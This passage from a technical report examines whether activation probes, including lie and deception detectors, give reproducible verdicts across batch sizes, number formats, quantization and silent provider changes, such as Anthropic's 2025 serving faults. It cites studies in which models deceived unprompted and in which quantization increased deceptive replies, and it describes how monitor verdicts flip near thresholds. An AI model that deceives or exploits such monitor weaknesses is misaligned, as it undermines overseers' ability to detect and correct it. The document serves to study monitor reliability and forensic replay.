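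The words differed because rounding changed which token ranked first when candidates were nearly tied. In bf16, changing the batch size altered the first token for 2.1% of texts, and at the 20th token a quarter of the paired replies differed. In fp16, 3.6% differed at the 20th token. In fp32, none of the replies diverged.

The rate of 0.12% to 0.15% for matching replies is an average over all the formats, so it understates the rate for a server that runs in bf16. When two bf16 runs differed only in batch size, 0.28% of verdicts (about one in 350) changed at the 20th token even though the tokens matched, compared with 0.04% for fp16. Some of these changes may come from differences in the text, because Khatri could compare tokens only at the four recorded positions. Two replies that differed at the 7th token and agreed again at the 10th would count as matching.

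When the models ran in fp32 and only the batch size varied, no verdict changed in 201,960 comparisons. This is strong evidence for these settings, but the comparisons cover only 1,870 distinct texts, each counted once for every combination of model, pair of batch sizes, probe design and position. Once the models began to write, almost none of the activations behind these verdicts matched bit for bit, although they typically differed by less than one part in a million. A verdict can therefore be reproducible even when the activations are not, so a failed bit-for-bit comparison like those Qin and colleagues ran does not by itself discredit a probe reading.

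The model's next token changed much more easily than the probes' verdicts. The bf16 change altered 2.1% of next tokens but only 0.14% of verdicts at the prompt. Near-ties were rare for the probes because they had only two possible answers and most texts scored far from the threshold between them.

### Why average accuracy hides changed verdicts

Developers usually judge a probe by its accuracy, the share of texts it classifies correctly. Suppose a probe classifies 900 of 1,000 replies correctly. On a different server setting, 14 classifications change from right to wrong and another 14 from wrong to right. Accuracy is still 90%, but 28 replies are now classified differently.

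Khatri's results follow this pattern closely. Between two runs, accuracy at the 20th token moved by an average of 0.31 percentage points, while 2.76% of verdicts changed, a figure about nine times as large. The changes almost cancelled out, with 6,671 verdicts switching from no to yes and 6,813 from yes to no. At the prompt, the share of verdicts that changed was only about twice the change in accuracy. The ranking of the texts by score barely moved. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, shifted by at most 0.05 percentage points.

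A company could therefore report truthfully that its probe's accuracy stays within a third of a point across server settings, even if one verdict in 36 depends on the setting. The accuracy figure may be enough for someone who runs a spam filter, but in a dispute over a single reply it is very weak evidence of whether the probe would give that reply the same verdict again. Khatri recommends that evaluations of such monitors report agreement example by example.

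### Replaying the reply or generating it again

An expert in the fraud case could rerun the original prompt and probe the new reply, or feed the recorded reply back through the model and probe that. By Khatri's figures, the second method gives much more consistent verdicts because it keeps the tokens fixed. In bf16, when only the batch size changed, 3.6% of verdicts at the 20th token changed overall, compared with 0.28% among replies with matching tokens.

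The gap is probably wider for the chatbot's reply, which is 500 tokens long and has many more chances to diverge. If the new reply diverged before the sentence about the court, it might not contain the word "convicted" for the probe to read. Khatri's models ran at temperature zero. If the chatbot ran at a higher temperature, the expert would also need the seed.

Khatri advises operators whose probes read generated text to use batch-invariant decoding, measure their own rate of changed verdicts, or re-encode the text deterministically before probing it. Re-encoding replays the reply under fixed settings as soon as it is finished, and the probe reads the replay instead of the live run. This requires an extra prefill for every reply and delays the verdict until the model has finished generating. It would be a great help in a dispute, though, because anyone with the weights, tokens and settings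 could repeat the pass that produced the operator's original reading, and the parties would not need to argue about which other requests shared the batch.

Khatri's comparisons don't cover the difference between decode and prefill, because both runs in every pair decoded their replies with a KV cache. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared cached decoding with recomputing the entire text at each step, which is closer to a replay. Over 32 steps, between 1.0% and 1.2% of token choices changed in each of three models in fp16, and none changed in fp32. These figures don't measure probe readings, but they suggest that this difference also comes from rounding.

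The paper's main experiment is harder to use. All 31,500 pairs of runs produced different texts, and in one model the paired runs' activations became almost unrelated after a single step. Changes of about 1%, the size Khatri measured, would be unlikely to cause that. The average gap between the two runs' probabilities was also about a hundred times larger than in the paper's own 32-step test. Something besides rounding may have differed between the runs, so the smaller figures are the safer guide.

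An investigator who doesn't know the original batch size can replay in fp32, even if the server ran in bf16. The numbers won't match the server's, but fp32 is apparently no worse an approximation than bf16 with a different batch size. Khatri found that when the tokens matched, 0.24% of verdicts at the 20th token changed between fp32 and bf16, compared with 0.28% between two bf16 runs with different batch sizes. Two experts who both use fp32 should also reach the same verdict as each other, though fp32 needs twice the memory of bf16.

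### How close a score is to the threshold

Whether a small change in the activations flips a probe's verdict depends on the margin, the distance between the probe's score and the threshold. This is easy to calculate for a linear probe. Linear probes are also a realistic case, since all eight published truth, lie and deception probes tested in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) were linear.

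Write the activation as *a*, the probe's weights as *w*, and the change between the original run and the replay as *δ*. The score is their sum of products, *w* · *a*, so it changes by

*w* · (*a* + *δ*) − *w* · *a* = *w* · *δ*

Suppose the weight vector *w* has length 1, the activation has length 100, and the replay is off by 1%, as in bf16. Then the error *δ* has length 1. The score moves most, by 1.0, if *δ* points exactly along *w*. If *δ* points in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions, its component along *w* is typically 1/√4096 = 1/64, so the score moves by about 0.016.

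These two figures lead to very different conclusions. If the errors are random in direction and follow a bell curve, about one replay in 1,500 would reverse the verdict on a score 0.05 above the threshold, and about one in four would reverse it at 0.01 above. In the worst case, rounding could reverse the verdict even on a score 0.9 above the threshold.

The real shift should fall between the two. It is probably larger than 0.016 because rounding errors are not random in direction. A format with a fixed number of digits makes bigger errors on bigger numbers, so the noise is strongest where the activations vary most. Khatri ranked the 50 main directions of variation in the activations by noise and by activation variance, and the two orders nearly matched (a rank correlation of 0.88). A probe trained on the same data is likely to rely on some of these directions. If the noise sat entirely within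 100 dimensions and the probe read only those, the typical shift would be 1/√100 = 0.1, six times the figure for noise in random directions.

Errors in different entries can also be correlated. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied each of 10,000 random inputs by a matrix, once alone and once in a batch of 16, and examined how the errors in the 1,024 outputs were related. If the errors had been independent, correlations between different outputs would have been negligible. They made up 9% of the total in bf16 and 47% in fp16. The matrices were random, not taken from a language model, so the shares may differ in a real model.

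Yashwanth finds these correlations reassuring. If the errors were independent, they should have changed which output was largest in 1.36% of the bf16 trials, but this never happened. One likely reason is that when the two leading outputs shift together, the gap between them stays the same. A probe lacks this protection because it compares its score with a fixed threshold, so a shared shift doesn't cancel out.

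The worst case of 1.0 is also unlikely, because the noise would have to line up exactly with a probe it has no connection to. Khatri's flip rates are too low for anything like that to happen routinely, at least on tasks where most scores are far from the threshold. Khatri also found that the probes' accuracy fell from 94.6% at the prompt to 87.7% at the 20th token, even where the two runs' tokens matched, and attributes the drop to scores that start out closer to the threshold. A probe reading a word in the middle of a 500-token reply may therefore have less room for error than one reading the prompt.

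### Reporting a range over several replays

When a score is close to the threshold, the verdict from a single replay can depend on which batch size the expert used. The expert can give a more accurate account by running the replay several times under different conditions and reporting the lowest and highest scores next to the threshold. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes meant to detect truth, similarly recommends that researchers report a measure of uncertainty with every readout.

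Suppose the threshold in the fraud case is 3.00 and the first replay scores 3.02. If seven further replays score between 2.97 and 3.06, the probe result for this reply is inconclusive, and the expert should report that. If all eight replays instead score between 4.10 and 4.16, the result is positive, and rounding is no reason to doubt it.

The replays have to differ from one another in the ways the original might have differed from them. Running one deterministic set-up eight times gives eight identical scores, and the resulting range of zero shows only that the set-up is repeatable. Changing the batch size is an easy way to sample the rounding error, since each batch size in Khatri's study behaved like an independent draw. An expert can also vary the number format and the type of GPU, and feed in the recorded tokens both all at once and one at a time with a KV cache. If the operator's records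 show which GPUs and number format it used, most of the replays should use those.

The threshold needs preserving too. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. According to the published description, the method averages the token scores in each reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of honest replies exceed it. The released code instead pooled the token scores from all the replies and set the threshold at the 99th percentile. The attempt matched the published performance only when it followed the code. Because the two rules can give different thresholds, and so different verdicts on the same activations, an operator needs to keep more than a citation to the paper to preserve its probe.

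A range like this accounts only for rounding. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) studied image-recognition models that developers had converted to run on small devices. When a conversion preserved the model's accuracy, the margin predicted which images would get a different answer. When a conversion was faulty, the model changed its answer even on images it had been confident about. Similarly, a change of batch size won't reverse a score far above the threshold, but a missing news article or the wrong chat template could, and every replay in the range would contain the same mistake.

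### Harder probes and larger models

Khatri's low rates come from favourable conditions. The models were small and dense (every token uses all the weights), and the batches held at most 16 requests, fewer than a busy server would handle. Each text took up only 128 tokens, compared with 2,000 in the fraud example. The tasks were easy, and probes correctly sorted 91% to 99% of the text messages, depending on the design and position. On the harder film reviews, accuracy at the reply tokens changed almost twice as much between settings. Khatri also trained each probe only once, so the results don't show how much verdicts would change if the probe were retrained. None of the probes was designed to detect lies or deception, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to server settings, because operators use them on harder material and allow few false alarms.

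Results for lie detectors suggest that their margins are smaller. On a varied set of deceptive replies, the main probe in *Did you lie?* reached a balanced accuracy of between 0.68 and 0.93 on twelve models, where 0.5 is guessing. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an average AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-weight Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion one, but these averages include replies in which the model had been told to deceive. The detector barely separated truthful replies from those in which the model had deceived without being told to. In one case, a deceptive reply about a donation shipment disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, and the two scores were within 0.01 of each other. Any threshold between those scores would leave both replies with almost no margin. If the chatbot's sentence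 about the firm was a lie, it would be an unprompted one.

Safety judgements may also be more sensitive to the batch than other judgements. Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* compared outputs for the same prompts under different batch conditions. In a local test, safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and correctness labels in 0.14%. These labels describe finished replies, not activations, and the local test was only the first stage of the study.

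*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for sabotage and deception on nine models, including Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Kimi K3, and every probe scored far lower on the smallest model in each family. If better scores come with wider margins, a change of batch size might reverse fewer verdicts on a large commercial model than on the models Khatri used. This is a guess, because nobody appears to have published a version of Khatri's comparison for large models, lie probes or mixture-of-experts models.

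The closest evidence for mixture-of-experts models concerns tokens. Karvonen and colleagues had models write replies with a known seed on several legitimate set-ups. They then replayed each reply in a single pass on one reference set-up, vLLM on an H200 GPU, and counted how often the sampler would have picked the same token. For the two dense models, about 99% of tokens matched whatever the original set-up. For the mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly all matched when the original had also run on the reference set-up, but the rate fell to 98% when the original had run across four GPUs, 97% on an older A100, and 95% with HuggingFace's software instead of vLLM. The choice of hardware and software for a replay may therefore matter more for mixture-of-experts models than it did in Khatri's tests. If so, the range over replays would be wider, and a range measured on a dense model would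 be a poor substitute.

An operator could settle this for its own system by running Khatri's comparison at several batch sizes on its usual GPUs. The comparison needs only the weights, the probe and a set of saved texts. The resulting rate of changed verdicts would apply to the model and probe in the dispute and would reflect any mixture-of-experts routing. An expert could report it beside the range for the disputed reply.

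## Reconstructing a reply from a quantized model

Khatri's runs all used 16-bit or 32-bit formats. Many operators instead quantize the weights, because a 4-bit copy needs about a quarter of the memory of a bf16 one. If the chatbot ran on a quantized copy, replaying the fraud reply on the original weights would recover the internal state of a slightly different model.

### How quantization changes a model

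Suppose a weight is 0.137. Near that number, bf16 values are about 0.001 apart, and the closest is 0.1367. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. If they are 0.1 apart, the weight is rounded to 0.1, and the error of 0.037 is more than a hundred times the error in bf16.

The size of the step depends on the neighbouring weights. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the largest weight in a block by 7, the highest number on a signed 4-bit scale. A block whose largest weight is 0.7 gets a step of 0.1. If the block also contained a weight of 2.1, the step would be 0.3 and a weight of 0.137 would round to zero. Smaller blocks limit this rounding error, but the file has to store a step for each one. Kaya (2026) made 4-bit copies of three small chat models in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* The copies took 4.5 bits per weight with 64 weights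 to a block, and 5 with 32. Other methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, choose the rounded values more carefully to disturb the model less.

Quantization rounds a model's weights once, when somebody converts the model, and every later reply uses the same rounded weights. Repeating the replay on the original weights shows the batch noise, which differs from run to run, but not the rounding error. An expert who replayed the original weights at eight batch sizes would get a narrow range of scores, and the score on the quantized copy that produced the reply could lie well outside it.

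When Kaya generated 100 replies a second time from the same bf16 weights, the text was identical for both models tested. The 8-bit copies wrote the same tokens as the originals in only 7% to 35% of replies, although their predictions on reference text were almost unchanged. At 4 bits, one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, complied with 34.8% of a set of harmful prompts, down from 45.0% in bf16. When Kaya replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size, the average change in behaviour fell to nearly zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the change, and scaling the error changed the behaviour roughly in proportion. The particular pattern of rounding errors therefore shifts a model's behaviour consistently in one direction.

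### Weights, caches and activations

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, list three kinds of quantization for trained models: weights only, weights and activations together, and the KV cache. The weights, activations and cache can each have a different precision. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) uses the label W4A16KV8 for a model with 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations and an 8-bit cache.

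A provider can change how the weights, cache or activations are quantized without renaming the model. Quantizing the weights changes their values, so a checksum would reveal the change to anyone allowed to compute one. The server rounds the cache or activations while it runs, which can leave the stored weights unchanged, so an investigator needs the server's settings as well as the weights.

If the original run used a quantized cache, it read rounded keys and values for earlier tokens, but a single prefill of the whole text normally recomputes them and uses them unrounded. The investigator has to round them in the same way or repeat the decoding step by step. The effect of the rounding may be modest at 8 bits, where Karvonen and colleagues found it comparable to switching between two legitimate implementations.

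Quantizing activations can lose information in a way that adding random noise does not. In 4-bit quantization with a step size set by the largest entry, any entry smaller than a fourteenth of the largest becomes zero. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found that the largest entry was often 7 to 47 times the typical (root-mean-square) size. When it is 14 times the typical size, every entry smaller than typical becomes zero. Engineers reduce this loss by mixing the entries before rounding, which spreads out the large values, and undoing the mixing afterwards.

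Even with mixing, four small models lost knowledge. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6% to 16% at the best settings, while their accuracy on factual questions without reference material fell by 10% to 23%. Facts that none of the other three models knew disappeared six to eight times as often as facts that all of them knew. If the firm in the fraud example is obscure, the served copy might have lost legal history that the full-precision model had learned. A replay at full precision could then give the false impression that the chatbot knew that history.

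### Internal readings in quantized copies

Singh and Sajjad compared the internals of several models of about 3 to 7 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They counted "dead" neurons, whose output stays near zero whatever the input, and found almost no difference. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. The number of neurons that contributed heavily to an answer changed more. Between 16 bits and 4 bits, it fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B but rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2. They saw nothing drastic enough to discourage quantization. Their counts are weak evidence about a single reply, though, because a count can stay the same while the neurons in it change.

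Signals related to truth also survive quantization. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested 4-bit and 2-bit versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on true and false statements. Most 4-bit models judged simple statements nearly as well as the originals. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 97.2% at 16 bits, 95.1% with AWQ and 96.8% with GPTQ. The quantization method sometimes made a large difference. On statements joined by "and", Qwen2.5-14B fell from 91.8% to 73.7% with AWQ but rose to 93.4% with GPTQ.

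Fu, Long and colleagues also trained probes on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and its AWQ copy, using five topics for training and a sixth for testing. In both versions, accuracy approached 100% in the upper layers, even when the prompt told the model to lie. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes on three models in NF4, a common 4-bit format, and reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000. Wording alone may explain part of those scores, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, reached 0.98 on one of the same benchmarks by comparing only the texts of the answers.

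These probes were trained and tested on quantized activations, but an investigator is more likely to have a probe trained at full precision. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on bf16 activations from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and a property related to refusals, then applied them unchanged to the quantized copies. Across 840 combinations of model, task, layer, training sample and quantization method, the median loss of AUROC was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the type of quantization. The loss exceeded 0.05 in 1.9% of combinations, and no probe's AUROC fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe.

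Rounding did more damage to finer readings of the activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable concept. In a separate paper, *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Duan applied an autoencoder trained on full-precision Gemma-2-2B, unchanged, to rounded versions of the model. All the models processed the same 500,000 tokens. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its values in the full-precision and rounded models had a correlation above 0.9.

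| Bits per weight | Average weight error | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 2.4% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

The 7-bit model predicted text better than the original, although almost a fifth of its features had degraded. An operator who checked only perplexity would have missed the damage. Weak features were the most likely to degrade. At 6 bits, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak value survived, compared with 5% of those in the bottom quarter.

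The 4-bit figure probably overstates the damage in a deployed model. Duan simulated plain round-to-nearest with a single step size for each channel of weights, while common 4-bit formats use smaller blocks or better methods. That may partly explain why Duan's probes lost so little on a similar Gemma model in NF4. The probes also looked for broad properties, which may rest on strong signals that survive rounding. An expert who relies on one narrow feature, such as one for court convictions, has much less reason to expect it to survive.

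### Whether the differences are too small to matter

A provider could reasonably argue from Duan's probe results that the choice of precision makes no practical difference. If the question is whether a probe still works in general, the evidence mostly supports the provider. In Chauhan (2026), *DECK*, probes for wrong answers scored an AUROC of 0.72 on a 4-bit copy of Llama-3-8B and 0.74 on the fp16 version. (Chauhan fitted a separate probe to each.)

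But AUROC does not depend on the threshold. If quantization raised every score by 0.1, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same. With the threshold of 3.00 from the earlier example, however, every reply that scored between 2.90 and 3.00 on the original model would now be positive.

Chauhan's measurements suggest that shifts of this size are plausible. The 4-bit and fp16 versions processed identical tokens, and their last-layer activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. For two activations of equal length, the distance between them is then

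√(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2

or 20% of that length. Changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 1.3% in Khatri's study, about a fifteenth as much. In the earlier example of a linear probe, batch noise in a random direction typically moved the score by about 0.016. An error of 20% would move it by about 0.3. A score 0.05 above the threshold is fairly safe against batch noise but not against this.

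Quantization can also change a model's behaviour on individual prompts while barely changing the averages. In Kaya's tests at 8 bits, the judgement of whether a reply complied with a harmful request changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, while the overall rate changed by about one percentage point. Those copies wrote their own replies, so a replay that keeps the tokens fixed should change fewer verdicts. The averages can also change more noticeably, as in *Jagged Robustness* (2026), which reports that a model gave deceptive replies more often after 4-bit quantization, although it still followed instructions well. Many of these probes are meant to detect deception, so a provider cannot safely assume that the original model and the copy would have treated the firm alike.

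Kaya found that 4-bit rounding moved activations along the direction associated with refusing requests, even in quantized copies that refused as often as the originals. A provider that tested only the copy's answers would miss this shift, which could change a probe's result.

### Replaying at the served precision

An investigator should therefore replay the reply on the same quantized weights that produced it, with the same rounding of the cache and activations. Two copies of a model quantized to the same number of bits can behave differently. Kaya found that, at 5 bits per weight, one kind of quantization made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to continue a harmful reply, while another had no significant effect. Set-ups described as 4-bit can also differ in which layers they round. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) describes one that leaves the final layer, which scores the candidate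 tokens, in bf16, whereas the one in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* rounds that layer to 4 bits as well.

It is safest for the provider to keep the quantized file. If only the original weights survive, an investigator can repeat the conversion, but needs the same tool, version and settings, plus any sample text the method used. The original weights cannot be recovered exactly from the quantized file, because a weight stored as 0.1 after rounding to the nearest tenth could have been anything between 0.05 and 0.15.

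The earlier advice to calculate in fp32 when the batch size is unknown can still apply. Quantized weights keep their rounded values when loaded into fp32, so the investigator can use the served weights and reduce rounding noise in the arithmetic. If the server also quantized activations, the replay has to include that step, because the rounding was part of the original calculation.

An expert who quantizes a model that the provider served in bf16 is no longer examining the model in dispute. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes in bf16 and 35 in 4 bits. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used NF4, a 4-bit format, to fit models of this size on one GPU, which was reasonable for comparing probes. Even in their study, Qwen3-32B produced invalid activations in NF4 on one set of questions, and they had to extract them again in 8 bits.

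A probe trained at full precision needs testing on the quantized copy before anyone relies on it. The tester can run labelled texts similar to the disputed reply through both versions of the model, then compare the probe's results text by text and check how often it raises false alarms. If the scores have shifted, resetting the threshold may be enough. If it isn't, the tester can retrain the probe on the quantized copy's activations, which worked well for Aiersilan and for Fu, Long and colleagues.

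Testing matters most if the chatbot company added an adapter. In Duan's experiments, adapters trained on an NF4 model cut probe AUROC by at least 0.05 in 54% of combinations, compared with 1.5% for the 8-bit and NF4 copies without adapters. Duan could repair probes degraded by adapters without new labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones.

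If the operator's probe flagged the reply at the time, a retrained probe or a new threshold produces a new result. The expert should report this result separately from the original flag, since the operator could not have acted on it when the reply went out.

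## The same model name, a changed system: version drift

A provider can quantize a model or change its server software, standing instructions or filters without changing the model name in a customer's log. Researchers call this drift. An investigator who tries to reproduce a reply under the same model name may therefore be using a different system from the one that generated it.

In a clear case of version drift, three faults made some of Claude's replies worse between early August and mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains them.

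### Three faults under unchanged names

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

| Fault | Where it arose | Models and dates (2025) | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Servers configured for a context of a million tokens | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished the rollout about two weeks later | 0.8% at first, 16% at the peak on 31 August |
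| Corrupted output | TPU servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | No figure published |
| Dropped tokens | The compiler for TPU servers | Haiku 3.5, from 25 August to 4 September; probably also Opus 3, until 12 September, and some Sonnet 4 requests | No figure published |

The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sharply increased the share of misrouted requests. After a request reached a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

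The corruption fault came from a performance optimization on misconfigured TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English reply might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The dropped-token fault arose in the sampler. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished at temperature zero, because some steps of the calculation ran in bf16 and others in fp32 and could rank different tokens first. It put in a workaround. Engineers rewrote the sampling code on 26 August 2025 and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in the approximate method the server used to find the *k* highest-scoring tokens quickly. The method should only have risked mistakes among the least likely candidates, but at certain batch sizes it returned completely wrong results.

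### Which replays remain valid

The dropped-token fault interferes least with a replay because it affected only the sampler. Replaying the recorded text still recovers the activations, apart from rounding noise.

Suppose the chatbot's model gave the true word, "acquitted", a probability of 60% and "convicted" 30%, but the sampler dropped "acquitted" and the chatbot wrote "convicted". The replay would correctly show that "acquitted" had the higher probability. At temperature zero, this would point to a faulty sampler. At a higher temperature, "convicted" could have come up by chance, and the investigator would need the seed to tell whether the sampler was at fault.

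Checking authorship is harder, because rerunning a repaired sampler with the recorded seed would give different tokens wherever the old one had dropped the most likely token. Those mismatches could look like tampering. Anthropic has since moved to an exact method and to fp32 for more of the steps, so its current sampler also differs slightly from the one it used before the fault. An investigator would need the exact software build from that week to reproduce the original tokens, and even that might not be enough. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran around it and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so adding a recorder to catch it could have made it disappear.

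The routing fault is more serious because it changed the system that did the calculation. McAllister doesn't explain how the long-context servers differed from the ordinary ones, but the replies became noticeably worse, which rounding alone probably wouldn't cause. If one of these servers wrote the sentence about the firm, a replay on an ordinary Sonnet 4 server would recover a state that the model was probably never in. Anthropic would need the long-context configuration from that day and a log of where the request went.

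Without the log, the investigator has only the published rates. At the peak, a Sonnet 4 request had about a one in six chance of reaching the wrong server. The peak rate was 0.18% through Amazon Bedrock and below 0.0004% through Vertex AI, so the chance that the disputed request was misrouted would depend heavily on which cloud service the chatbot company used.

The corruption fault is hard to classify because the post-mortem doesn't locate the error within the calculation. If the error came after the last layer, a replay can still recover the original activations. If it came earlier, the server would have computed wrong activations and might have stored wrong keys and values that later tokens used. A replay on a repaired server would then produce correct activations instead of the original faulty ones. The replay would probably show that a stray Thai character had almost no chance of appearing,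 but an investigator would see the same result if somebody had inserted the character afterwards.

### Why detection took weeks

Anthropic took 30 days to fix the routing fault. Its benchmarks and safety tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading users' conversations unless the users had submitted them as feedback. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

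A provider's statement that its monitoring found nothing wrong on the day of a disputed reply is therefore weak evidence that the server was working properly. The delay also affects how long providers need to keep logs. A provider that deleted routing records after two weeks would have lost the records from 5 August before it knew they mattered.

Early notices can also be incomplete. On 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), ten minutes before announcing that it had found the root causes. Anyone who had checked the page the day before would not have known to question an Opus 3 reply.

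Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on its production systems. This should catch some faults sooner, but the company still asks users to report bad replies.

### Changes to the text the model receives

The product built around a model can change what the model reads even when the weights and servers work normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such case. On 26 March 2026, the company began clearing old reasoning from Claude Code sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have done this once per session, but until 10 April a bug repeated it on every later turn, so the model kept working without the reasons for its earlier steps.

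A replay has to leave out the deleted reasoning, just as it has to leave out text that context editing removes. The company's account of the bug gives its dates and trigger, so an investigator can tell which sessions the bug may have affected, but not what the model read on a particular turn.

On 16 April Anthropic also added an instruction telling Claude to keep most final replies to 100 words. Tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. Replaying a reply from those four days requires the system prompt that included the instruction.

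*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which somebody changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok for users of the social network X.

### One set of weights, several hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host the model, and one name then covers several separately built systems. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, uses its *K2 Vendor Verifier* to compare other companies' hosted copies with its own service. The test sends each host the same requests and records when the model calls a tool, such as a search. A similarity score falls if the hosted copy calls a tool when Moonshot's service does not, or the reverse.

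Some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity to Moonshot's own service. Moonshot treats 73% as acceptable because its service also varies between runs. The November 2025 test of Kimi K2 Thinking used a temperature of 1.0, so part of any gap is due to chance. In that test, Moonshot's service made 1,958 tool calls and the copy at Fireworks, an American host, made 1,703. All of these calls were correctly formed, so checking only their format would have shown no difference.

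A low score shows that the systems behave differently but not why. Quantization is one possible cause. Moonshot AI's later test suite, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, includes long mathematics answers because short tests can miss quantization damage and KV cache bugs.

The chat template can also change while the model name stays the same. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer running Kimi K2 on vLLM, which at first could parse only 218 of more than 1,200 attempted tool calls. vLLM now advises people to use copies of the model whose templates Moonshot updated after a particular commit (a recorded revision of the files). Two operators who downloaded Kimi K2 a few weeks apart could therefore have the same weights but different templates.

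If the chatbot in the fraud example ran on an open model, the investigator would need more than the name "Kimi K2" from the company's records. They would also need to know which host ran the model, which revision of the files it used and what its settings were, and the host may not have kept those settings.

### Aliases, snapshots and fingerprints

A model name can be an alias, which the provider can point to a new version at any time, or it can identify a snapshot, a fixed version whose name often includes a date. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, lists gpt-5.6 as an alias that currently points to gpt-5.6-sol.

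Until its 4.6 generation, Anthropic gave model snapshots dated names and offered undated aliases that moved to the newest snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, an undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 now refers permanently to a single snapshot, and any updated version gets a new name. Anthropic promises to keep the weights and the model's configuration fixed. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, and the company says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of unexpected behaviour under an unchanged name. The routing and dropped-token faults of 2025 arose in these parts.

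In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 look for flaws in small neural networks that screen radiotherapy planning requests. They accessed it on 2 November as claude-opus-5-5. They took this name for an alias, which could later point to different weights, so they limited their results to the model "as it was served on that day". Under Anthropic's rules, the name is a snapshot, so the weights should stay the same.

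The researchers' caution was still reasonable for the rest of the system. The interface added the date, the account's email address and other text to every session. Its safety classifier also cut off some replies and told the model not to produce that content again. An investigator who replayed only the researchers' instructions would leave all of this out.

OpenAI offers dated snapshots of many older models, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only an undated name for the company's flagship, which OpenAI also gives as the default snapshot. A log entry reading "gpt-6-astra" therefore has no date or version number that would reveal a later change.

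According to the third-party *AI Model Tracker*, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026 and redirected the name gemini-3-pro-preview, which looked specific to that model, to the newer 3.1 version. Anyone who later repeated an old request under that name would have received an answer from a different model.

Some providers also return an identifier with each reply. OpenAI's was a string called the system fingerprint, meant to represent the server set-up that produced the reply. (It has nothing to do with fingerprints of activations.) Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether it could tie a safety finding to one fixed system. They write *r*(*i*; *c*) for the configuration that a name *i* leads to in circumstances *c*, which include the time, the region and the user's account. The name is stable if

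*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in the range that matters,

where *s* is one and the same configuration throughout. A claim about a system whose name fails this test may have been true, but nobody can later find the system that it was about.

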